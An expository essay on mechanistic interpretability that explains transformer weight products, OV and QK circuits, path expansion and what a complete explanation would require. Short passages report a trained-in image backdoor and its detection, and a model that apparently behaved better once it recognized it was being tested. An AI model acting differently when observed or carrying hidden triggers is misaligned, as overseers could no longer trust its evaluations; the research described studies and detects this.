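# Explaining a transformer from its weights: mathematical frameworks and what counts as a complete explanation

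## The parts of a transformer and the idea of explaining it from its weights

A transformer is a neural network that works on sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vaswani and colleagues introduced the design in 2017, and most large language models use its decoder-only form, which takes a text and scores every token in a fixed vocabulary as a possible next token. Engineers specify the steps of the computation, but training sets the weights, which are the numbers those steps use.

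Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to find out what a model's learned weights do. In one branch, researchers multiply the weight matrices together, hoping that each number in the product will relate an input token to a possible output token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) worked this out for small transformers and gave the field much of its vocabulary. Knowing the parts of a transformer makes it easier to discuss how much such a product explains and what would make the explanation complete.

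### From a sentence to a prediction

If the text "The keys are on the" splits into five tokens, one per word, the model has to predict the sixth. A reasonable guess would be "table".

Each token enters as a one-hot vector, a column with one entry per vocabulary item (about 50,000 in the models of Elhage and colleagues), all zeros except for a single 1. Write t_i for the vector at position i. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into a much shorter vector:

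```
x_i = W_E t_i
```

Because t_i has a single 1, this multiplication picks out one column of W_E. That column is a short vector with d_model entries, typically 768 in those same small models. It is the first state of the residual stream, the vector kept at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Layers can't overwrite the stream, so to delete something, a layer has to add the negative of what is there.

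At the fifth position the stream starts out as the embedding of "the" and holds nothing about keys. Attention layers are the only parts of the model that move information from one position to another. Each consists of several heads that run in parallel, and a head has four matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V each map a stream vector down to a short vector (a query, a key and a value, typically of 64 entries), and W_O maps back up to the width of the stream. For a head at position i that reads from positions j up to and including i:

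```
score:    s_ij = x_i^T W_QK x_j / √d_head       with W_QK = W_Q^T W_K
pattern:  A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k≤i exp(s_ik)
output:   h_i  = Σ_j≤i A_ij W_OV x_j            with W_OV = W_O W_V
```

The score is the dot product of the query at i with the key at j, divided by a constant. The second line applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The third line multiplies the stream vector at each earlier position by W_OV and takes the average of the results, weighted by the pattern. So W_QK determines which positions the head reads from and W_OV determines what it moves from them, and one can study the two separately. Code usually stacks the results of all heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into blocks, one per head, which shows that the layer's output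 is the sum of its heads' outputs.

A transformer needs a separate mechanism to represent word order. Many models add a position vector to the embedding. The small models just mentioned add it only to the copies of the stream from which the heads compute queries and keys, so position affects where a head attends but not the content it moves.

After the attention layer comes an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron), which acts on each position by itself:

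```
m_i = W_out g(W_in x_i)
```

W_in typically has four times as many rows as the stream has dimensions. Each row produces one number, and the activation function g then acts on each number separately. The usual choices for g are ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and keeps positive ones, and GeLU, a smoothed version of ReLU. The resulting numbers are the layer's neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat each neuron as a small memory: its weights in W_in detect a pattern in the stream, and its weights in W_out are the vector the layer adds in proportion to the match.

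The model also normalizes the input to each layer. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Some newer models, such as Llama 2, use RMSNorm, which leaves out the subtraction.

When the last layer has added its output, the unembedding matrix W_U turns the stream vector at each position into logits, one score per vocabulary token:

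```
logits_i = W_U x_i
```

A final softmax converts logits to probabilities. If the model predicts well, the logit for "table" at the fifth position is among the largest. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, since adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Which steps are linear

A step is linear if the output for a sum of inputs is the sum of the separate outputs, and if scaling the input scales the output by the same factor. Multiplication by a matrix is linear. Two such multiplications in a row can be combined into a single matrix, which makes it possible to multiply a model out. Linearity also lets us split the prediction into parts. The final stream vector is the token's embedding plus everything the heads and MLP layers added, so (ignoring the last normalization) the logits are W_U times the embedding, plus W_U times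 each head's output, plus W_U times each MLP layer's output.

Three operations in a transformer are nonlinear: the softmax in each attention head, the activation function in each MLP layer, and the division in each normalization. They make the model harder to explain from its weights, though not equally so.

The softmax affects only the pattern A_ij. Once those numbers are given, the rest of the head is linear in the stream. The score that goes into the softmax is nearly as easy to handle because it is bilinear, meaning linear in x_i for a fixed x_j and vice versa. Normalization also causes little difficulty. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by the gain are fixed linear maps that can be multiplied into the neighbouring matrices. The remaining step divides the vector at each position by a single number, which changes its length but not its direction. The activation function is the most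 serious obstacle. Every path through an MLP layer passes through it, and its effect on each neuron depends on that neuron's value, so W_in and W_out don't combine into one matrix.

### Why a single weight means little

Suppose the entry in row 12, column 400 of some head's W_V in a trained model is 0.3. A different model with a different number in that place behaves in exactly the same way, so we can't explain what the 0.3 is for on its own.

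To build it, take any rotation R of the d_model-dimensional space. Multiply the matrices that write to the stream (W_E, W_O and W_out) by R on the left, and the matrices that read from it (W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_in and W_U) by R^T on the right, and turn any position vectors along with them. Every stream vector x is now Rx. But R^T R is the identity, so

```
(W_V R^T)(R x) = W_V x
```

and the same cancellation happens wherever a layer reads. The division in normalization survives too, because rotations preserve length, provided the gain and the subtraction of the mean have already gone into the neighbouring matrices. All the logits come out as before, while practically every weight has changed. Elhage and colleagues express this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis: nothing in the architecture makes its 400th coordinate a more natural thing to look at than any slanted direction.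 The matrices inside a head have a further freedom, since any invertible matrix M can go between them, as in (W_O M^-1)(M W_V) = W_O W_V. This is one reason to work with W_OV and W_QK and to leave the four separate matrices alone.

Now consider the product W_U W_OV W_E. In the rotated model it becomes

```
(W_U R^T)(R W_OV R^T)(R W_E) = W_U W_OV W_E
```

and nothing has changed. The product has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For a head in the first layer, and with normalization set aside, the entry in the column for "keys" and the row for "table" is the amount that the head adds directly to the logit of "table" per unit of attention it pays to "keys". That is a definite statement about the model, and one can read it without knowing anything about the coordinates in between. The plain product W_U W_E has the same form, and gives the effect of the present token on the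 logits when no layer intervenes.

A number that survives rotation still isn't necessarily readable. The product W_in W_E survives it, and its entries give how strongly each token pushes each neuron up or down. These entries are facts about the model because the neurons can't be rotated. Ferrando and colleagues give the algebra for why an elementwise nonlinearity rules this out. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0), but if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees to (√2, 0), then apply ReLU and rotate back, we get (1, −1) again. So a neuron is a real unit of the network in a way that a coordinate of the stream is not, but we don't know in advance what neuron 1,730 stands for. Products that start and end at tokens are easier to read because we already know what a token like "table" stands for.

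The one known exception to the rule about raw weights is the transformers that Gao and colleagues (2025) trained under a constraint that forces most weights to zero. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) uses an automated procedure to write a short explanation of when each nonzero weight should be active, then checks the explanation on new data. The argument from rotation has little force against such models because the training constraint in effect determines the basis, since rotating a matrix of mostly zeros would fill it with nonzero numbers.

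### Weights and activations

Most interpretability research starts from activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular input. A researcher runs many inputs through the model, records what some component does, and looks for a description that fits. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, object that the description then depends on the dataset and inherits its biases. They work on the image half of CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in a common space. An earlier method ran a large image collection through CLIP and matched each head's outputs to phrases, which gave a coarse label such as "colours" for a whole head. Gentile and colleagues instead factor each head's W_OV, without using any images, into pairs of directions, one the head reads from and one it writes to. They then describe each written direction as a combination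 of a few phrases. For the strongest direction in one head, the phrases were "late december", "winterwear" and "barren trees in winter".

This is more detailed than one label per head, and it holds for any input. Despite the term "data-free", it relies on outside material, since people supply the list of phrases and CLIP's text encoder places them in the space. Gentile and colleagues note that how much a direction contributes in practice still depends on the input and on where the head attends.

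Reading the weights alone can make a connection look important when it hardly affects the model's prediction. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a one-layer transformer with an MLP layer and no normalization, and computed the weight products that connect its tokens to its logits. For the token "IN", the largest entry on the direct route to the logits is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with an "E", other routes through the model lower the logit for "utions" enough that this large entry hardly affects the prediction.

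To find which connections are useful, Turner and colleagues used ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a model's computation to see what changes. They deleted single entries from the products and measured the average change in loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. If the loss rises when an entry is deleted, the entry was helping. The "utions" entry turned out to be very slightly harmful. This test needs data, so the resulting explanation no longer comes from the weights alone. But I don't see how to avoid such tests if the aim is to explain what a model does on the text it is actually given.

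### From vision models to attention-only transformers

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace efforts to see inside neural networks to 1980s work on how networks distribute concepts over many units, and then through studies of image networks in the 2010s and a wave of research on what information can be extracted from a language model's activations. The practice of reading algorithms from a network's weights comes from the Circuits thread, a series of articles in the online journal Distill about an image classifier called InceptionV1.

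*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series by claiming that networks consist of features joined by weights. A feature here is a quantity that the network computes from its input and that corresponds to a direction in a layer's activation space. Often the direction is a single neuron. For example, some neurons in InceptionV1 respond to curves at a particular angle, and the weights into them from simpler curve detectors form the shape of the curve. A researcher who knows what two connected neurons respond to can interpret the weight between them.

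Many neurons are hard to explain this way. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues also found a clean car detector in one layer, and the next layer spreads its signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. They called this superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions or neurons, so that features overlap. It is possible because an n-dimensional space has only n directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are almost at right angles, and it causes little error as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition makes weights harder to read, because if two connected neurons each respond to five features, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections.

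Transformers have many opportunities for superposition. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier MLP layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and all those neurons have to communicate through the stream. The odd entry for "utions" probably has the same cause. The model of Turner and colleagues has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 dimensions, so its 4,096 by 4,096 table of direct effects has rank at most 256, and training cannot set each entry independently.

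The Circuits researchers had also multiplied matrices. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program. All of them are visible, but one has to work out what the values stand for. To connect neurons several layers apart, the researchers multiplied the weights in between and ignored the nonlinear steps. This sometimes revealed a simpler structure, but it could also mislead them. For example, some neurons detect the boundary between a finely textured region and a smooth one, whichever side the texture is on. Earlier neurons excite such a detector in one arrangement and inhibit it in the other, and the two effects cancel in the product, so the neurons appear unconnected.

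An attention-only transformer avoids this problem because it has no activation function between its tokens and its logits. Elhage and colleagues therefore studied models with at most two layers and no MLP layers, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers that combined attention and MLPs. They also chose these models partly because attention heads posed problems that had not come up in the vision work. They reported "much less success in understanding MLP layers" and called this a major weakness. Earlier studies of attention had mostly described the patterns that heads produce, but Elhage and colleagues wanted to explain the model's whole mechanism, from tokens to logits.

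## What a complete explanation would have to achieve

Whether Elhage and colleagues explained the whole mechanism depends on what would count as success. Researchers who speak of fully explaining a network may have any of six standards in mind:

1. The explanation is exact: it computes the same function as the model.
2. Every parameter has a meaning that one can state.
3. The explanation is faithful: it describes the mechanism the model uses and does more than match its outputs.
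4. It holds on inputs unlike the training data.
5. It is short enough for a person to hold in mind.
6. It is the only explanation that fits.

An explanation can meet some of these requirements and fail others, so it helps to choose which ones to aim for before starting. Rotating the residual stream changes the raw weights without changing what the model computes, so the requirement about parameters has to apply to the numbers in some equivalent form of the model, such as the entries of W_U W_OV W_E.

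### Why exactness is not enough

For a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one could tabulate the 50,000 logits it produces for every possible text of five tokens. The table would have about 3 × 10^23 rows. It would compute the same function as the model on those texts, including gibberish that never occurs in training. Each entry would have a clear meaning, namely the logit that a particular token gets after a particular text. The table would also be unique in a thin sense, because no two people could fill it in differently.

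Yet this table is long, and it is not a faithful explanation because it doesn't show how the model works. Two sorting programs with different algorithms have identical tables of inputs and outputs, and two transformers could likewise share a table while their heads attend to different words.

Adding the mechanism doesn't by itself make an explanation good. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) discuss what they call the straightforward explanation of a network, the full trace of its computation on a given input. For "The keys are on the", the trace would list every query, key, score and sum on the way to the logits. The trace is exact and follows the real steps in causal order. Ayonrinde and Jaburi still don't consider it a good explanation, because it compresses nothing, treats every input separately and gives no new predictions.

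Nobody can check an explanation against 10^23 texts, so researchers compare outputs or activations on a sample. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues argue in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) that this is too weak. A replacement for part of a model can reproduce its activations almost perfectly using rough heuristics that the model doesn't use. A sample of ordinary inputs also won't reveal a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained into a model to appear only when a trigger is present. To test this, they trained a classifier on photographs of house numbers, then stamped a small black diamond on a tenth of the training images and labelled those images "9". Comparing the classifier's behaviour on clean images before and after doesn't reveal the change.

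Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues instead compute a similarity score from the weights, which equals 1 exactly when two models compute the same function up to a positive factor. It detected the backdoor and traced it to the digit 9, but it only works for networks that use multiplication in place of the usual activation functions and softmax. The score also seems too weak to check that two networks have the same internal logic, as they present it, because by design it doesn't depend on whether a computation sits in one neuron or many, or in one layer or several. Two networks that compute the same function by different steps would also score 1, so the score establishes exactness on all inputs but not faithfulness.

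### The kind of understanding one has of a database

Elhage and colleagues discuss completeness in a passage headed "Do We 'Fully Understand' One-Layer Models?". The model has one attention layer and no MLP layer, and they rewrite it as a set of tables. One table, W_U W_E, represents the direct route, and each head has two more. They call the first, W_U W_OV W_E, the OV circuit. The second, the QK circuit, is W_E^T W_QK W_E, which has the same shape and scores how strongly one token attends to another.

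"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" says that whether its one-layer attention-only models are "fully understood" depends on what one means by the phrase. It claims the kind of understanding one can have of a giant linear regression by looking at its weights, or of a large database by knowing what it means to query it. There is "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but the tables contain far too much for anyone to hold the model in their head.

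Regression is a good comparison. Suppose a regression predicts house prices by multiplying each of 100,000 measurements by a coefficient and adding up the results. Someone who knows this can say what any coefficient does and, with enough time, work out any prediction by hand, but would still struggle to say what the regression has learned about houses. In John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, a man answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding the language. Elhage and colleagues also call the model a "compressed Chinese room", which they unpack into a giant pile of cards bearing such rules.

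Judged against the six standards, this kind of understanding is exact for the model analysed, which leaves out normalization, because the tables come from rearranging the model's own equations. It also holds on unusual inputs, because the derivation uses no data and so isn't tied to the training distribution.

It is also faithful, or close to it. The model never forms the product W_U W_OV W_E, but it does apply those matrices one after another, and the result is the same linear map. The tables also keep where a head attends separate from what it moves, as the head itself does. (As the "utions" entry showed, it takes data to tell which entries matter on real text.)

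The entries have meanings, but they must be interpreted carefully. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that has a weight of zero for a token because another head attends to the same token and produces the needed effect. The model still uses the token through the other head. Regressions have the same problem when two variables are correlated. If large houses have more rooms, the fit can shift weight between floor area and number of rooms with little effect on the predictions. Scores in a QK circuit also aren't comparable between different query tokens.

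The tables clearly fail on length. A model with 12 heads has 25 tables of 2.5 billion entries each, or about 62 billion numbers. If its stream has 768 dimensions, the model itself has only about 80 million weights, so multiplying the weights out into tables makes the description nearly 800 times longer, though every number then refers to tokens. Summarizing a head as "copies names" shortens the description again, but nobody can compute logits from that summary.

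The passage doesn't discuss whether a complete explanation would be unique. Two people who multiply out the same model's weights will get the same tables, because the products don't depend on the coordinates used for the residual stream, but they could summarize those tables differently. Elhage and colleagues, for example, considered several definitions of a head that "copies" and weren't sure that any of them was right.

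### Ranking explanations

If the tables are too long and the summaries inexact, one needs some way to decide which explanation is better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a framework for this based on the philosophy of science. An explanation must first be valid, which for them means that it

- concerns the network itself and not the wider system around it,
- refers to things that really exist in the network,
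- traces a continuous causal chain from cause to effect, and
- makes predictions that could turn out false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi then compare valid explanations by their "explanatory virtues", properties they take to be signs of truth. They collect these from four traditions and consider the most important to be simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. A fruitful explanation assigns a high probability to data that its author had not seen.

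Being hard to vary comes from the physicist David Deutsch. The Greek myth that explains winter by Demeter's grief for her daughter would give the same predictions with different gods in it, whereas every detail of the theory that the Earth's axis is tilted contributes to what it predicts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define this with a score for an explanation E:

```
hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)
```

Here k measures how complex the explanation is. E is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score, that is, if every small edit that improves the fit increases the complexity by at least as much.

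The one-layer tables do better than the straightforward trace on some of these virtues. The same 25 tables apply to every input, while the trace must be redone for each one. Whether the tables are simple depends on the measure. They are much less simple than the raw weights if we count entries, but about as simple if we use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates something, because a few lines of code compute the tables from the weights. Neither measure has much to do with whether a person can keep the tables in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list a good definition of simplicity among the field's open problems.

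The framework is meant for choosing between explanations, so it doesn't define when an explanation is complete. It also allows that virtues can conflict and that researchers with different goals may weigh them differently.

### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers sometimes have to choose between competing explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a case in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same model, trained on a task from group theory. Both explanations looked valid, but their mechanisms were inconsistent with each other.

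Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated how common this could be, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logic gates. One is to compute "a or b" and "a and b", then check that the first is true and the second is false. Another is to compute "a and not b" and "b and not a", then check that either is true. An explanation has to specify which gates the network uses and which neurons implement them.

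They searched in two directions. In the first, they enumerated sub-networks and kept the 85 that still computed XOR without error when everything outside them was deleted. They then looked for ways to read every neuron in each sub-network as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 readings per sub-network, or 45,543 explanations in all.

In the second approach, Méloux and colleagues started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that could hold its intermediate results. They tested a match by changing an intermediate result in the algorithm, making the corresponding change to the neurons, and checking that the algorithm and the network gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms on this network. Both matched perfectly, with a total of 159 different ways to assign their intermediate results to neurons.

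They then trained many networks on various logic gates, with two to five neurons per hidden layer. As the layers grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had exactly one explanation of the first kind, even though the search undercounted them by skipping the denser sub-networks. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks.

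These numbers probably overstate the problem for language models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so a wrong explanation can easily fit them. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to about four. They acknowledge that large transformers may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to go away at scale should show why.

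A network can also have many explanations partly because researchers are allowed to delete most of it. The one-layer tables avoid this because they come from multiplying out the whole model, which deletes nothing, but they can still be interpreted in different ways. As a related remedy, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out.

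It is an open question whether a complete explanation must be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. An explanation may be good enough if it predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. But uniqueness matters for some uses. If 85 sub-networks can each produce a behaviour, disabling a neuron in one of them may do nothing to remove it.

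### Whether complete understanding is a sensible aim

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from the goal of complete reverse-engineering. The team considers even near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach". It suspects that networks have some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for performance. On this view, researchers have had their successes with the legible part and have made little progress on the tail.

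The team's own experience contributed to the decision. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a model's activations as combinations of a few features, which researchers hope are interpretable. Researchers judged these networks largely by how small the approximation error was. But the error never reached zero, and the team couldn't say how much understanding a given amount of error corresponded to. It now recommends measuring progress by "proxy tasks", concrete problems that stand in for a larger safety goal.

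Researchers can use a partial explanation of a model without explaining the rest of it, as Anthropic did when testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the tests had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. In his summary of a July 2025 conversation with Nanda, the interviewer Rob Wiblin describes the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time.

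The team is also wary of toy models and tiny language models because their quirks may not carry over to larger systems. This is a serious objection to studying attention-only transformers as a way to make current models safer, but it matters less if the aim is to learn what a complete explanation looks like.

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argues that researchers often can't tell from a model's behaviour which hypothesis about it is right, for example whether it is scheming, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail. He admits that full understanding has no watertight definition, but doesn't think this is what holds the field back. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest available tests,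 he writes, so researchers can begin with weaker tests and tighten them. One such test, causal scrubbing, checks whether a model still performs well after interventions that should make no difference if the explanation is correct.

As evidence of progress, Gao compares his weight-sparse models with a 2022 study that explained how a small model picks the right name to complete a sentence. That explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads and left out the MLP layers. In the weight-sparse models, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single dimensions within a head) are enough for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao notes that the comparison is inexact, because his group trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining an existing one. The clean circuits are also selected, and neurons picked at random from the same models are generally much harder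 to interpret. So far, this understanding is also partial, though more rigorous.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply to the DeepMind team, objects instead that the pragmatic approach compares interpretability research with methods that don't look inside the model, even though looking inside takes extra work. The research that survives is whatever won the comparison, whether or not it improved anyone's understanding. The essay concludes that researchers should either "commit to understanding the machine or commit to moving the metric."

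This choice seems too stark. The DeepMind team allows proxy tasks that test understanding directly, such as predicting the effect of an intervention or finding a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Still, the risk described in the essay is real, because a comparison on a practical task rewards understanding only when it helps with that task.

How complete an explanation must be depends a good deal on whether the goal is to find something in a model or to rule it out. Finding one relevant direction was enough to show that a model recognizes when it is being tested. Showing that a model has no backdoor requires accounting for every part that could contain one, and a backdoor could easily be in a long tail of unexplained heuristics.

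A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone could ever do this, because no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. That may well be right for large models, but in the one-layer attention model, hidden structure can be ruled out without holding all the detail in mind. The model's logits are a sum of one term for the direct route and one for each head, and nothing else contributes to them. Someone who wants to know why the model favours "table" after "The keys are on the" can look up the entries for those few tokens and ignore the other 62 billion entries.

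## Turning a one-layer attention model into readable tables

Looking up a prediction this way works only if the logits are a sum of table entries. Elhage and colleagues derive this sum in a few lines of algebra, starting from a model with no layers.

### A model with no layers

Without layers, the model turns a token into a vector and turns that vector straight into logits:

```
logits_i = W_U W_E t_i
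```

No information moves between positions, so the model makes the same prediction after "the" in every text. W_U W_E has one column for each possible current token. The loss is lowest when each entry in a column is the logarithm of how often the corresponding token comes next, plus a constant shared by the whole column. If "Obama" follows "Barack" nine times in ten in the training data, the ideal entry is the logarithm of 0.9 plus that constant. The model can learn only these statistics about pairs of neighbouring tokens, or bigrams.

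Usually it can only approximate them, because the stream is much narrower than the vocabulary, which limits the table's rank. Elhage and colleagues compare this to Levy and Goldberg's 2014 observation that many early word embeddings amount to factorizations of a log-likelihood matrix.

Despite its name, the unembedding matrix W_U shouldn't undo W_E. If it did, the largest entry in each column of W_U W_E would be the one for the current token, and the model would predict that every token repeats.

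The product W_U W_E also appears in every deeper transformer, because a token's embedding can reach the unembedding through the residual stream alone. In a deeper model, the product no longer has to match the bigram statistics, since other parts of the model predict some of them. Elhage and colleagues found that it often helps with pairs that no general grammatical rule covers, such as "Barack" and "Obama".

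### A head as one operation on the whole text

Now add an attention layer. A head multiplies every stream vector by W_OV and mixes the results across positions according to its attention pattern A, and the order of these two operations makes no difference. If we put the stream vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix X, the head's output at all positions is

```
W_OV X A^T
```

where W_OV acts within each column and A^T mixes the columns. Elhage and colleagues write the same thing as (A ⊗ W_OV) X.

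The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which for matrices is also known as the Kronecker product. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, define A ⊗ B as the block matrix that results from replacing each entry of A with a copy of B multiplied by that entry. Take a text of two tokens. The first position can only attend to itself, and suppose the second pays 0.75 of its attention to the first position and 0.25 to itself:

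```
A = [ 1      0    ]      A ⊗ W_OV = [ W_OV         0         ]
    [ 0.75   0.25 ]                 [ 0.75 W_OV    0.25 W_OV ]
```

The block matrix multiplies one long column made by stacking x_1 on top of x_2. Its lower blocks give 0.75 W_OV x_1 + 0.25 W_OV x_2, the head's output at the second position.

Nobody would build this matrix for a real text. With a stream of 768 dimensions and the 2,048 tokens that these models can take in, it would have about 1.6 million rows. The notation is useful because of a rule for multiplying such products:

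```
(A ⊗ B)(C ⊗ D) = (AC) ⊗ (BD)
```

Matrices that mix positions multiply only each other, and so do matrices that act on single vectors. An operation that moves nothing between positions has the identity matrix on the left of ⊗, so embedding a text is written Id ⊗ W_E.

### Multiplying out the layers

A one-layer attention-only model embeds the tokens, adds the output of each head to the stream, and unembeds the result. As a product, with the last step on the left, this is

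```
T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E)
```

The Id in the middle factor stands for the stream itself, which carries the embeddings past the layer unchanged. Multiplying out the brackets and applying the rule for ⊗ gives

```
T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E  +  Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)
```

This is path expansion. The original product has one factor for each stage of the model, and the sum has one term for each route from the input tokens to the logits. A model with 12 heads has 13 terms, namely the direct path and one path through each head. At a single position i the formula becomes

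```
logits_i = W_U W_E t_i  +  Σ_h Σ_j≤i A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j
```

The algebra is exact but omits normalization and biases. In an attention-only model, the biases mostly add a fixed vector to the logits.

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) had derived the same structure nine months earlier in *Attention is not all you need*, while studying what happens when attention layers are stacked without residual connections or MLP layers. They proved that the vectors at all positions converge to a single vector at a doubly exponential rate as depth grows. Their proof breaks the network into paths, each of which goes through one head per layer. Each path contributes a product of attention patterns, which depends on the input, and a fixed product of weight matrices.

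Dong and colleagues include residual connections by adding to each layer a "head 0" whose attention pattern and weights are both the identity. A network with L layers of H heads then has (H + 1)^L paths, so two layers of 12 heads give 169. Elhage and colleagues credit Dong and colleagues with the decomposition and describe their own contribution as applying this type of thinking to interpretability. It matters for interpretability that the paths begin and end at tokens, but Dong and colleagues didn't need this for their proof.

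### Two circuits for each head

Each head's term has two parts. The OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E, gives the effect of an attended token on the logits. The attention pattern comes from the QK circuit:

```
A = softmax( t^T (W_E^T W_QK W_E) t / √d_head )
```

Here t is the matrix whose columns are the one-hot token vectors, and the softmax runs over the current and earlier positions. The QK circuit maps one token through the query matrix and another through the key matrix, then takes the dot product of the results. The OV circuit maps one token through the value and output matrices to the logits.

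So the current token affects how much the head attends to "keys", but not how each unit of that attention changes the logits. If the head puts 0.3 of its attention on "keys" at both "on" and "the", then "keys" makes the same contribution to the logits at both positions.

The softmax is the only nonlinear step left. Elhage and colleagues handle it with a thought experiment in which they run the model on a text, record every head's attention pattern, and then run the model on the same text again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens. This justifies studying the OV circuits separately, but it doesn't explain the patterns, and a pattern recorded on one text may be wrong for another. O'Neill (2025), in *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor*, restates the circuits in category theory as compositions of linear maps, and also has to leave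 softmax for later work.

The QK circuit also leaves out word order. O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, writes out what happens when a model adds position vectors p to the stream vectors before computing the score. Leaving out the constant, the score splits into four terms:

```
(x_i + p_i)^T W_QK (x_j + p_j)
   =  x_i^T W_QK x_j  +  x_i^T W_QK p_j  +  p_i^T W_QK x_j  +  p_i^T W_QK p_j
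```

Only the first of these is in the token-to-token table. The models of Elhage and colleagues add position vectors at this point, so the remaining terms matter there too. A few heads in their one-layer models attend mainly by position, including one that attends to either the current token or the previous one. This is possible because the position vectors consist of sines and cosines, so moving one token along the text rotates them. W_QK can contain the rotation that aligns each position with the one before it.

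Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which apply a different bilinear form at each distance between two tokens. Each head therefore has a separate QK table for every distance.

### A model with three tokens

The derivation is easier to trust after working through a case by hand. Take a vocabulary of a, b and c, a stream with two dimensions and one head. The columns of W_E are the embeddings of the three tokens, the rows of W_U produce their logits, and W_OV swaps the two coordinates of a vector and doubles them:

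```
W_E = [ 1  0  1 ]     W_OV = [ 0  2 ]     W_U = [  0   1 ]
      [ 0  1  1 ]            [ 2  0 ]           [  1   0 ]

[ -1  -1 ]
```

Suppose the text is "a b" and the head, at the second position, puts 0.75 of its attention on a and 0.25 on b. The QK circuit produces this pattern if b's score for a, after division by the constant, is about 1.10 higher than b's score for itself, because e^1.10 is about 3, the ratio of 0.75 to 0.25.

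An ordinary forward pass works with stream vectors:

```
embedding of b:           (0, 1)
head output:              0.75 · (0, 2) + 0.25 · (2, 0)  =  (0.5, 1.5)
stream after the layer:   (0, 1) + (0.5, 1.5)            =  (0.5, 2.5)
logits of a, b, c:        (2.5, 0.5, -3)
```

We first multiply the matrices in the sum of paths to produce tables. Each column belongs to an input token and each row to an output token.

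```
direct path, W_U W_E            OV circuit, W_U W_OV W_E

          a    b    c                     a    b    c
   a      0    1    1              a      2    0    2
   b      1    0    1              b      0    2    2
   c     -1   -1   -2              c     -2   -2   -4
```

Now we need one column of the first table and two of the second:

```
direct path from b:        (1, 0, -1)
attention to a:    0.75 ·  (2, 0, -2)  =  (1.5, 0,   -1.5)
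attention to b:    0.25 ·  (0, 2, -2)  =  (0,   0.5, -0.5)
total:                                    (2.5, 0.5, -3)
```

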